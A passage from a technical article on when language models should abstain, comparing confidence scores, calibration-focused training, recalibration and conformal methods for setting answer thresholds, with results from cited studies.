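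Compared with that copy, abstention training avoided about 28 errors and lost about 28 right answers, which breaks even at λ = 1 and is a net loss at any lower penalty. The labels recorded what the model knew before tuning, and ordinary tuning raised its accuracy well above that level. Zhang, Diao and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss occurs because replacing answers with "It is not known" removes them from the training data, leaving the model less to learn from. On ParaRel topics absent from training, where ordinary tuning helped much less, abstention training did far better, avoiding 51 errors while losing 19 right answers.

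Labels can also go out of date when an operator changes the system around the model. A question that a model cannot answer from memory may be easy once the model can look up documents. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies R-Tuning to models with document search and labels each question by whether the model can answer it with the retrieved text. An operator who adds search to a model trained to abstain based on memory alone would need to relabel the questions this way and retrain the model.

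When the stakes change, a new error penalty also generally means retraining the model or switching to another, as He and colleagues observe. Retraining a small model with public weights takes little computing. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, each penalty took between 21 and 33 GPU-hours.

### The case for a fixed policy

A fixed policy is simple to run. The model either answers or abstains in a single response, so the operator does not need access to its internal probabilities or extra software to compare a score with a threshold. Training a model to recognise uncertainty can also work better than measuring its uncertainty afterwards. Zhang, Diao and colleagues compared R-Tuning-U with an ordinarily tuned model whose confidence was based on how often ten sampled answers to each test question agreed. R-Tuning-U was better at ranking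 right answers above wrong ones in all 12 comparisons, and it did not need the extra samples.

Fixing the threshold also narrows the learning task, because the model only has to learn which side of that threshold a question falls on, rather than accurate confidence across the whole range. Mohamadi and colleagues make this argument for training the decision directly. It fits the λ = 1 model's results on MATH, where the model avoided almost half the errors and lost hardly any right answers.

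Teaching a model to abstain does not have to make it less useful for other work. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate their models on tasks such as summarising and creative writing. The original model scored 8.62 out of 10, and the two tuned versions they tested scored 8.61 and 8.56.

A fixed threshold can protect people as well as restrict them. An impatient user cannot lower it before asking about a drug dose, and an operator cannot leave it at zero by mistake. The developer can measure the error rate before release knowing that nobody will change the threshold afterwards, although the rate will still depend on what people ask. This protection matters most when users are poor judges of how much a mistake would harm them.

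The best single threshold to fix depends on who will use the model. If operators will filter its answers, a low threshold such as 0.5 is safer, because they can remove answers but cannot restore ones the model withheld. A model that reaches the public without a filter needs a threshold high enough for the most serious questions people will ask it.

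## Confidence scores that a deployer can threshold

An operator who wants to set the threshold outside the model needs a confidence score for every answer. Several methods produce one, and they differ in how much compute and access to the model they need. Most of these scores are badly calibrated at first, so some researchers now train models to report their own probability of being right.

### Where the scores come from

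A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token before choosing it. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. This takes almost no extra computation, because the token probabilities are already computed. But three tokens at 90% each come to 73% and six come to 53%, so a longer wording of the same answer gets a lower score. Averaging the probabilities instead of multiplying them removes most of this effect.

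Token probabilities work less well in models that reason before they answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, averaged the probabilities of the answer tokens in a model they had trained to reason. The calibration error was 0.36, because the model usually settled on an answer during its reasoning and then gave the answer tokens probabilities near 1. The score still ranked correct answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72.

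A second approach is to ask the model about its own knowledge and read the token probabilities of the reply. Kadavath and colleagues introduced one such score, P(True), in 2022. The software shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and takes the probability of "true" as the score. Kadavath and colleagues also introduced P(IK), short for "I know", which estimates whether the model knows the answer before it has given one. They trained an extra part of the model to make this estimate, but a simpler version uses the token probabilities when the model is asked whether it knows the answer.

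*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested P(True) and the simpler version of P(IK) on short factual questions with 12 versions of four small open models. P(IK) did nearly as well as P(True), with an average AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.75, and an operator can use it to send a hard question elsewhere without generating an answer first. Neither raw score is usable as a probability. With t = 0.75 applied to the raw P(True) scores, the models earned 0.65 points per question under the credit version of the scoring, less than the 0.75 they would have earned by always abstaining.

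The simplest method is to prompt the model for a confidence percentage along with its answer. This works with any model and uses only a few extra tokens. In a variant called top-k, the deployer prompts for several candidate answers with a probability for each, and keeps the most probable one.

An operator can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten samples match, the score is 0.7, but the model has to generate ten answers to produce it. Longer answers rarely match word for word, so semantic entropy measures how much they vary in meaning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, sampled five answers to each question, used a second model to group those that meant the same thing, and estimated each group's probability from the token probabilities. The entropy is zero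 if all the probability is in one group and about 1.6 if it is spread evenly over five. Because this isn't a scale from 0 to 1, an operator needs labelled questions to convert it into a probability. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, since a model that has absorbed a popular misconception may repeat it in every sample.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. It adds little computation per question but requires access to the model's weights and labelled training examples. Damani and colleagues trained a simple probe that had an AUROC of only 0.55, even on the kind of question it was trained for.

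Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, had more success with internal signals. Just before a model wrote its first word, they compared its highest score for a word that begins an answer with its highest score for one that begins an abstention. Across ten open models and three benchmarks, the margin between these scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, though it still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. A classifier trained on the few internal components that drive the margin made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin itself. The unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or lacked a necessary document, so the method may do less well on questions that have an answer the model tends to get wrong.

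*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) measured several of these scores on one model, Llama 3 8B, using trivia questions. The model is now old, but the table gives an idea of how useful each score is.

| Score | Access needed | Extra cost per question | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | Text | A longer answer | 0.31 | 0.64 |
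| Top-k | Text | A few candidate answers | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | A second short query | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | Almost none | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Agreement among samples | Text | Several more answers | 0.11 | 0.82 |

Agreement among samples was best on both measures but took the most compute. The probability of the answer's tokens ranked answers nearly as well with almost no extra compute, and an operator can correct its poor calibration using labelled questions. P(True) did much worse here than in Moon's tests, so an operator can't assume that a score that works on one model will work on another.

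Anyone who runs an open model can compute all of these scores. With a closed model, the operator gets only what the provider's programming interface (API) returns. Every API returns text, which is enough for stated confidence and for agreement among samples, since an operator can pay to send the same question ten times. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence*, describe both internal activations and repeated sampling as infeasible for closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, which is too strong for sampling. Providers may return token probabilities for one model and withhold them for another, so an operator should check the current documentation for the exact model before relying on them.

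### One reward for every threshold

Stated confidence needs the least access to the model, which makes it the most useful score to improve by training. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), mainly at ByteDance's AI laboratory Seed, derived a reward for this training from the same threshold scoring that a fixed policy uses.

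The derivation is short if it starts from the credit version, in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. Suppose the model reports confidence p, and software shows the answer if p is above t. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For every threshold between 0 and p, the user sees the answer and the score is c. For every threshold between p and 1, the user sees an abstention and the score is t. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the average score is

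p·c + ∫ₚ¹ t dt = p·c + (1 − p²)/2

Doubling this and subtracting 1 doesn't change which report scores best, and leaves

2p·c − p²

Now suppose that the answer's true probability of being right is q. Then c equals 1 with probability q, and the expected reward is

2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

The last term is zero if the model reports p = q and lowers the reward otherwise. A reward that gives an honest report the best expected score is called a proper scoring rule. If q is 0.8, reporting 80% earns 0.64 on average, reporting 100% earns 0.60 and reporting 50% earns 0.55. The other term, q², grows with the chance of being right, so the model also does best by giving its most probable answer.

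Training a model to report p honestly therefore prepares it for any threshold. Whatever t an operator chooses, showing only the answers with p above t follows Chow's rule.

This holds exactly only for a model that has learned to report p perfectly, and the training signal is weakest near the top of the scale, where the strictest users need the most accuracy. A model that reports 99.5% when the true probability is 98% loses only about 0.0002 points of reward. As an earlier example showed, a user with t = 0.99 loses a full point per answer on average from the same error.

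Wu, Liu and colleagues tried to correct this by giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, so that the reward penalizes confident errors more heavily. The reward stays proper as long as every threshold has some weight. If a developer left out all thresholds below 0.5, the model would have no reason to distinguish a 20% chance from a 40% one.

Damani and colleagues had already reached the same formula by another route. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, a penalty known as the Brier score:

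c − (p − c)²

Since c is either 0 or 1, c² equals c, and the expression simplifies to 2p·c − p².

Some proper scoring rules cannot replace the Brier score here. Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score, which gives ln p for a right answer and ln(1 − p) for a wrong one when the reported confidence is p, can favor deliberately wrong answers. Suppose a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. If the model reports 50%, its expected total is 0.5 points for correctness minus 0.69 from the logarithmic score, or −0.19. It would do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong, report 0% confidence and score 0. The same is true whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Under the Brier score, the deliberately wrong answer also scores 0, but a best answer with probability q of being right has an expected total of q² if the model reports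 q, so the wrong answer never does better.

### What training for honest reports achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. For each question, the model produced its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and then a confidence score.

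A copy trained only on correctness got 63.0% of the test questions right, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. The RLCR model got 62.1% right, with a calibration error of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. Honest reporting therefore cost about one right answer per hundred questions at most. (How RLCR compares with separate confidence classifiers is a question for the later comparison of fixed and adjustable policies.)

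On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.40 before any training, 0.46 after training on correctness alone and 0.21 after RLCR. RLCR did much better than the alternatives, but an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still too large for an operator to set t = 0.9 on a new kind of question and expect at least 90% of the answers given to be correct.

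Bani-Harouni and colleagues, whose method is also called Rewarding Doubt, use the logarithmic score but avoid its flaw by training only the confidence, not the answer. The model answers first, training treats that answer as fixed, and the reward applies only to the confidence stated afterward. The model therefore can't gain by choosing a worse answer, and training has no direct effect on accuracy. They trained Llama 3 8B on trivia and report substantially better calibration, including on new tasks. The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, which is too coarse for strict uses. For example, thresholds of 0.92 and 0.99 let through the same answers, because only a 10 passes either one.

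Wu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They first tried stating a random threshold in each prompt, but this had little effect on when the model abstained, so they had the model state its confidence instead. In one version, the model gave a confidence for each step of its solution, and the software multiplied these together.

The evaluation used BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The main measure is the logarithm of how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves over answering every question, with the right and wrong counts averaged over all thresholds. The version with step-by-step confidence scored 0.806 and GPT-5 scored 0.207, but GPT-5 had no special training for this test and was only prompted to give its confidence.

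| Model | Right with no abstentions | Log-scale gain | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B trained on correctness alone | 36.1% | 0.101 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.207 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.515 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-4B, one confidence per answer | 39.5% | 0.802 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence per step, multiplied | 38.5% | 0.806 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, more weight on extreme thresholds | 36.4% | 1.097 | 0.85 |
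| Qwen3-4B, critic's estimate | 38.7% | 1.202 | 0.88 |

An answer with confidence p is given at a fraction p of all thresholds, so the gain is the logarithm of the ratio of average confidence in right answers to average confidence in wrong ones. If the logarithm is natural, as the other figures suggest, the small model was on average 2.2 times as confident when right as when wrong. For GPT-5, the ratio was 1.2. Halving every confidence would leave the gain unchanged, so the gain does not measure calibration.

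It also measures improvement from a starting point, and GPT-5 started much higher. Although the training made the small model much better at recognising its errors, GPT-5 still gave about 2.6 right answers for each wrong one, averaged over all thresholds, compared with 1.4 for the small model.

The score in the last row comes from the critic, a second network that the reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, uses during training to predict how well each attempt will do. The critic's prediction at the end of an answer can serve as a confidence score. It had the largest gain, but an operator can use it only if the developer supplies the critic along with the model.

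The stated confidence carried over only partly to another subject. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, the version with one confidence per answer got 5.8% right and had an AUROC of 0.70, up from 0.56 before training. Its calibration error of 0.46 was about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's but worse than Grok 4's 0.31. At t = 0.5, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 54% of the questions. Since it could answer so few correctly, it must have answered at least 40% of all the questions wrongly. The critic's estimate carried over less well, with a calibration error of 0.67.

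### Faults in stated confidence

Most models have had no such training, and the confidence they state may have little to do with their internal probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues asked 30 open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks, and compared the ratings with the probabilities the models gave to their chosen options. Across questions, the correlation averaged only 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

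A low correlation between stated confidence and internal probability doesn't show which is wrong, because internal probabilities can be miscalibrated too. But the stated ratings were also poor when checked against the correct answers. Instruction-tuned models had an average calibration error of 0.29, compared with 0.19 for their base models. Adding approval or criticism to the prompt raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the internal probability. A user's tone could therefore push more answers over a deployer's threshold.

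Stated confidence also clusters at a few high values. In nine of the 12 model versions that Moon tested, 84% to 100% of the stated confidence scores were 90% or higher. When made to answer every question, the 12 versions got only 35% to 61% right. With scores like these, moving the threshold between 0% and 90% hardly changes what the user sees.

A model's token probabilities may hold more information about its confidence than the number it states. Moon also averaged the whole numbers from 0 to 100 for each model, weighting each number by the probability the model gave it. For the released version of OLMo 3 7B, which stated at least 90% confidence on 93% of the questions, this average had an AUROC of 0.79. The method requires token probabilities, so an operator who gets only text can't use it.

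Training can also cause confidence scores to bunch. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 on examples with target confidences, and in two of three runs the model ended up stating 29% for about 99% of its answers. A score this close to constant is useless for choosing which questions to answer. The same procedure worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to use 14 different values. These were short runs on worked examples rather than reinforcement learning, so they aren't evidence against RLCR.

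### Overconfidence from preference training

Developers usually train a model first on example responses, then on pairs of responses so that it learns to favour the one people or other models preferred. Moon measured how this second step affects confidence in four open training recipes, using 500 multiple-choice questions. Moon took the average probability the model gave its chosen option and subtracted the share of questions it answered correctly.

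This overconfidence rose in all four recipes, by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. The recipes are related and used preference data from only two lineages, so they are weaker evidence than recipes from four independent developers would be.

Temperature scaling removed most of the damage. This method divides the model's raw scores for the options by a single number, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. With two options and a temperature of 2, a probability of 90% becomes 75%. After Moon fitted a temperature to each version, the calibration error was between 0.015 lower and 0.006 higher with preference training than without it, and the AUROC was between 0.016 lower and 0.007 higher. Preference training had therefore made the probabilities more extreme without much harming the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

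An operator with access to token probabilities and some labelled questions can make this correction. If only stated percentages are available, the operator can use labelled questions to adjust those instead, but no adjustment can separate answers that all have a stated confidence of 95%.

### Judging a score by the decisions it supports

Calibration error and AUROC each describe one property of a score, and an operator cares about both only because they affect decisions. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues propose a single measure based on the decisions themselves, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS). Like the training reward derived above, it averages a score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. But it uses the penalty version, in which a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). An answer with confidence p appears at every threshold up to p, so its average score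 is

- p if the answer is right
- p + ln(1 − p) if the answer is wrong

A wrong answer with 50% confidence loses about 0.2 points, one with 90% loses 1.4 and one with 99% loses 3.6. Honest reporting again has the best expected score, but overstating confidence now loses more than understating it by a similar amount. If the true probability is 80%, reporting 60% scores 0.06 points lower on average than reporting 80% would, and reporting 99% scores 0.41 lower. With the training reward, the losses are 0.040 and 0.036 (or half that before the doubling). The difference comes from the extra weight that the penalty version gives to strict users, described earlier.

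Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues computed the score for 12 models, all now old. On SimpleQA, every model scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. On AIME competition problems, GPT-4o got 11.7% right and scored −5.06, which implies a typical confidence of about 99.9% in its wrong answers. The open model GPT-oss got 75.0% right and scored 0.57.

Models that look similar on the usual measures can still score differently. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had nearly the same calibration error (68.1% and 68.8%) and ranked their answers about equally well, but they scored −2.97 and −1.26. Llama gave more of its wrong answers with near-certain confidence. Asking Llama for three candidate answers with probabilities, instead of one answer with a confidence, raised its score to −0.25.

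Using labelled questions to adjust Llama's stated confidence raised the score further, to 0.02. That is a large improvement on −2.97 but hardly better than the 0 that a model gets by never answering. A model that was right on 20% of questions and reported 20% confidence for all of them would also score 0.02. The adjusted confidence was therefore of little use for choosing which answers to show.

The score rewards accuracy as well as honest confidence, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that a model knows its limits better. It also has no lower bound. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses the score to evaluate AI agents, notes that a single failure with near-certain confidence can dominate the result. A wrong answer with 100% confidence would make the average infinitely negative, so anyone computing the score has to cap confidence. Such an answer loses 3.6 points with a cap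 of 99% and 5.9 with a cap of 99.9%.

Averaging a system's score over all thresholds makes sense for a developer whose users have many different needs. An operator who already knows the penalty for an error in one product can score the system only at the threshold that matches that penalty.

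## Thresholds set on labelled data, with and without guarantees

An operator can use a calibration set (labelled questions from the intended use) in two ways. The first is to correct the confidence score, so that answers scored at 80% are right 80% of the time, and then apply the threshold t that follows from the error penalty. The second is to leave the score unchanged and search for a cut-off that keeps errors under a chosen limit. This second method can come with a statistical guarantee, though usually not on the error rate that users notice.

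### Recalibrating the score

Temperature scaling adjusts all the probabilities with a single number, so it can correct uniform overconfidence but nothing more irregular. The right temperature also changes when the model does. In the four training recipes that Moon compared, the fitted temperature was between 1.5 and 2.2 before preference training and between 2.7 and 3.6 after it. For OLMo 3 it rose from 2.19 to 3.57. With two options, a raw probability of 95% becomes 79% at a temperature of 2.19 and 70% at 3.57. If an operator with a threshold of t = 0.75 updated the model but kept the old temperature, the system would show that answer when it should have abstained.

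Isotonic regression, which Moon credits to a 2002 paper by Zadrozny and Elkan, assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. The software sorts the labelled answers by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the group with the higher score has the lower accuracy. For example, if 70% of 50 answers with a score of 0.8 are right, but only 60% of 50 answers with a score of 0.9 are, both groups get a probability of 65%. The result is a step function that converts any raw score into a probability. It can correct scores that are too high in one range and too low in another, but it needs more data than fitting a single temperature does, and no threshold on the probability can separate answers on the same step.

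Neither method shows how far off the corrected probabilities might be. If the top step of the staircase contains 20 labelled answers, all of them right, isotonic regression assigns them a probability of 100%, which passes any threshold. But a model that is right only 86% of the time in that range would get all 20 right in about one calibration set in 20.

Moon measured how the number of labels affected results for OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, using isotonic regression on the P(True) score. Under the penalty version of the scoring, the model averaged −0.887 points per question with the raw P(True) score. Recalibrating with 100 labels raised the average to −0.042, with 200 labels to 0.023, and with all 2,540 labels to 0.036. Always abstaining earns 0, so abstaining on every question would have been slightly better than recalibrating with 100 labels, while 200 labels gave most of the improvement that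 all 2,540 did. These figures come from one model, and another sample of 100 questions might have given a different result.

At t = 0.9, the score was still slightly below zero (−0.016) even with 2,540 labels. This may be partly because all the labels came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, while half of the test questions came from PopQA, which asks about people and things ranging from famous to obscure.

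### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos and colleagues took another approach in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). The operator chooses a limit α on the error rate, and the labelled data determine the threshold. For abstention, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Run the model on n labelled questions, and record the confidence score of each answer and whether the answer is right.
2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers that score at or above it.
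3. Use the lowest threshold at which (wrong answers + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α.

With 499 labelled questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold can let through 24 wrong answers, because (24 + 1)/500 is exactly 5%.

This works because the new question can be treated as one more added to the 499. If all 500 come from the same source in random order, the new question is equally likely to be any of them. At a threshold that lets through at most 25 wrong answers among the 500, the chance that the new question gets one of those wrong answers is at most 25 in 500, or 5%. Nobody has graded the new answer yet, so the algorithm counts it as wrong. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never lets through more wrong answers.

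This argument holds even if the score is not a probability, because only the order of the scores matters. An operator can therefore skip recalibration. With a poor score, the limit still holds, but the model abstains more often.

The extra 1 matters most when there are few labels. With a limit of 5% and fewer than 19 labelled questions, 1/(n + 1) exceeds the limit, so the system has to abstain on every question.

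The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected. If many operators each followed the algorithm with their own 499 questions and a score fine enough to have no ties, their true error rates would average 5%, but nearly half would be above 5% and about one in twenty above 6.7%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5% has to allow only 16 wrong answers instead of 24. The limit of 16 comes from the exact binomial distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder formula, adds 5.5 percentage points to the measured rate at this sample size, which would rule out giving any answers.

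### Few errors overall, many among the answers

This algorithm limits the overall error rate, not the selective error rate, which counts only answered questions. A system that answers 400 of the 499 questions and gets 24 wrong has a selective error rate of 6%. A system with a worse score might answer only 100 and also get 24 wrong, for a selective error rate of 24%. Both satisfy the same 5% limit on overall error.

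An operator who wants to limit how many mistakes reach customers in a month can still use the overall rate, but someone deciding whether to believe a particular answer needs the selective rate.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) used a conformal method to decide when a language model should abstain, and knew of no earlier work that had done so. They tested Gemini Pro, a model from 2023. For each question, the model gave a main answer and ten further samples, then estimated how many of the ten meant the same as the main answer. They used this estimate as the confidence score and compared it with the probability of the main answer's tokens.

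The two test beds were 4,000 questions from Temporal Sequences and 1,000 from TriviaQA. Temporal Sequences asks when somebody could have visited a place, given where other people saw them during the day. A fifth of each set was used for testing. The table gives averages over ten random draws of the calibration set, which had 3,200 labels for Temporal Sequences and 800 for TriviaQA. The last column is the overall error rate divided by coverage.

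| Questions | Limit α | Score | Overall error rate | Abstained | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | Matching samples | 3.5% | 33.1% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | Token probability | 3.8% | 61.4% | 10% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | Matching samples | 14.2% | 11.5% | 16% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | Matching samples | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | Token probability | 6.2% | 54.4% | 14% |

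Every overall error rate was within its limit. On Temporal Sequences, where answers are sometimes long, the system answered far more questions using matching samples than using token probability, and had a lower selective error rate.

On TriviaQA, tightening the limit from 20% to 10% raised the share of the system's answers that were wrong from 16% to 20%. The overall error rate still halved, because the system answered 35% of the questions instead of 88%. The answers that the stricter threshold removed had been wrong only about 13% of the time, so the score must have ranked many wrong answers near the top. This can happen when a model repeats the same mistake in every sample.

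A coarser version of the score did even worse. The model compared its main answer with each of ten samples separately and counted the matches, so the score was a whole number from 0 to 10. With a 10% limit and 800 labels from TriviaQA, the system abstained on every question. Even if it had answered only when all ten samples matched, it would have given wrong answers to more than 10% of all questions.

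Results with very small calibration sets agree with the arithmetic above. On Temporal Sequences, with a 5% limit on the overall error rate, the system abstained on everything when it had 10 or 15 labels. Without the extra 1 in the formula, the threshold set on 10 labels gave an overall error rate of 7.9%.

(Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also report results for stricter methods meant to hold with 95% confidence, but some of these do not fit the formulas they give. With 10 labels and no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%, so a method with a 10% limit should abstain on everything. On Temporal Sequences, one of these methods abstained on only 20% of the questions.)

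Most of the overall error rates in the table are well below their limits, so the system could have answered more questions. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) offers a way to use the part of the limit that the standard algorithm leaves unused. Its test on real data was image classification, so the gain for language models is unknown. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the guarantee from the average loss to the average over the worst cases, which may suit uses where a few mistakes cause most of the harm. But both the original method and this extension require a loss that never increases as the threshold gets stricter. The overall error rate meets this requirement, but the TriviaQA results show that the selective error rate can rise as the threshold gets stricter.

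### Limiting the share of answers that are wrong

Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method calculates, for a given threshold, the highest selective error rate consistent with the labelled answers at a chosen confidence level. It then uses binary search to look for a threshold at which this upper bound meets the target. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues object that binary search relies on the error rate moving in one direction as the threshold changes, so it may miss a threshold that would have met the target.

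Learn then Test, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2021, avoids this problem by testing thresholds from a list chosen in advance. Each threshold's selective error rate is assumed to be above the limit, and the operator can use the threshold only if the labelled answers make that assumption implausible. Testing more thresholds raises the risk that a bad one passes by chance, so the method makes the tests stricter to keep the overall risk of passing any bad threshold at, say, 5%. The operator can then choose the passing threshold at which the model answers the most questions.

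For a single threshold fixed in advance, an operator who grades 299 answers and finds no errors can state with 95% confidence that the selective error rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n answers would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. If the operator finds one error, the same claim requires 473 graded answers.

| Selective error rate below | Answers needed with no errors | Answers needed with one error |
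|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Only answered questions count towards these totals. A system that answers 20% of questions must be given about 1,500 questions to produce 299 answers, though the abstentions don't need grading. A threshold that only just meets the limit also needs far more labels than the table shows, because a system with a true error rate of 0.9% will rarely give 299 answers in a row without a mistake.

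An operator who uses the same labels to choose and test a threshold needs more of them. If the operator tests ten thresholds and divides the 5% risk equally among them, each needs 528 answers without an error to show an error rate below 1%. The operator can avoid this by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, and stopping at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%, but the strictest threshold lets through the fewest answers, so it may fail because there are too few to grade. Alternatively, the operator can choose the threshold on one set of questions and test it on a second set, for which the figures in the table apply.

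Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, also aim at the selective rate. They argue that the useful figure is the chance that an answer is right given that the system gave one, since anyone can see whether it answered. In their procedure, the operator chooses a coverage level instead of an error limit. To answer half of the questions, the operator sets the threshold at the median confidence score in the calibration set. Standard conformal arguments then guarantee that coverage on new questions will be very close to half. This step needs no reference answers.

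The second step uses the labels to calculate a lower bound on selective accuracy. Apart from small corrections for sample size, the bound is

selective accuracy ≥ (share of right answers kept × accuracy with no abstentions) ÷ coverage

In the 100-question example, a threshold of 0.75 keeps 43 of the 64 right answers, or 67%, at 50% coverage. The formula gives 0.67 × 0.64 ÷ 0.5, or 86%, which is the selective accuracy found earlier.

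However, the derivation treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy. If a model gets 64 of 100 questions right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 54% to 73%, and the bound changes in proportion. The formula gives a reasonable estimate, but not the finite-sample guarantee that Xu and colleagues claim.

They also propose a new confidence score, which measures how strongly the layers thought to store factual knowledge change the model's internal representation of the text as it produces an answer. They expect these layers to change the representation more when the model has relevant knowledge. A small classifier combines these measurements with the token probabilities. On six datasets covering factual questions, science, arithmetic and common sense, the score's AUROC for Gemma 3 4B was between 0.71 and 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for token probabilities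 alone.

The abstention procedure had an average selective accuracy of 75.0%, the highest of the methods compared, so about one in four of the answers it gave was wrong. Building the score took eight of every ten labelled questions, setting the threshold took one, and testing took one. Most of the scores in the main comparison used no labels, so part of the advantage may come from the additional data.

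### Removing claims instead of withholding answers

In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto proposed filtering long answers claim by claim, so that one wrong statement doesn't require withholding nine correct ones. Software splits the answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a threshold. The threshold is set on labelled data so that, in a chosen share of cases, a reference source supports every remaining claim.

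An answer counts as an error here if even one unsupported claim remains, so the standard is much stricter for long answers than for short ones. If ten claims were each 99% likely to be right and their errors were independent, the answer would have about a 90% chance of containing no errors. But if the software deletes every claim, the answer counts as a success, much as an abstention does under a limit on the overall error rate. Interpreting the guarantee therefore also requires knowing how much text remains.

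Xu and colleagues raise a different objection, that checking whether a reference supports each claim can still let through incomplete or misleading answers. For example, a filter might keep the statement that a drug relieves pain but delete the warning about who should not take it, because the model was less sure of the warning. Every remaining claim would be true, but the answer could do more harm than an abstention.

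### When the new questions differ

All of these guarantees require the calibration questions and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. This holds when both are random samples from the same stream of questions, but generally not when a company uses a public benchmark to set the threshold for its customer service.

Moon fitted the isotonic correction to P(True) on one dataset and applied the threshold to the other, using the 12 model versions described earlier. With labels from TriviaQA and test questions from PopQA, the models answered 29% of the questions at t = 0.75. They earned 0.684 points per question under the credit version of the scoring, less than the 0.75 for always abstaining. These figures imply that only about 52% of the answers were right, although the threshold was meant to allow only answers with at least a 75%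 chance of being right.

The opposite transfer, from PopQA labels to TriviaQA test questions, made the models too cautious. At t = 0.75, they answered 11% of the questions and scored 0.765 points. About 89% of those answers were right, so the threshold could have been lower. When the labels and test questions came from the same mixture, the models answered 17% of the questions and scored 0.762.

The isotonic correction never reverses the order of the scores, so changing the source of the labels only moved the cut-off. An operator who has set a threshold on the wrong kind of question may therefore be able to correct it with a modest number of new labels, without a new confidence score. The datasets differ in topic, difficulty and how well known their subjects are, so Moon's test can't show which difference mattered.

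A conformal threshold would have the same problem, because it is also set using labelled questions. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that are not exchangeable, but an operator still needs some information about how the new questions differ. Without that information, even a large calibration set is no guide to questions unlike those it contains.

Abstentions can also change the questions users ask. A user who gets "I don't know" may rephrase the question until the system answers. Each attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass the threshold, so the error rate per user can be higher than the error rate per question. Labelled questions collected before launch will contain few of these repeated attempts.

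### Averages and grading mistakes

A guaranteed error limit over all questions does not guarantee the same limit for each topic or person. Suppose 90% of the questions to a pharmacy's AI assistant are routine and get wrong answers 3% of the time, while the other 10% are about doses and get wrong answers 23% of the time. The overall error rate is exactly 5%, so the assistant meets a 5% limit despite its much higher error rate on dose questions.

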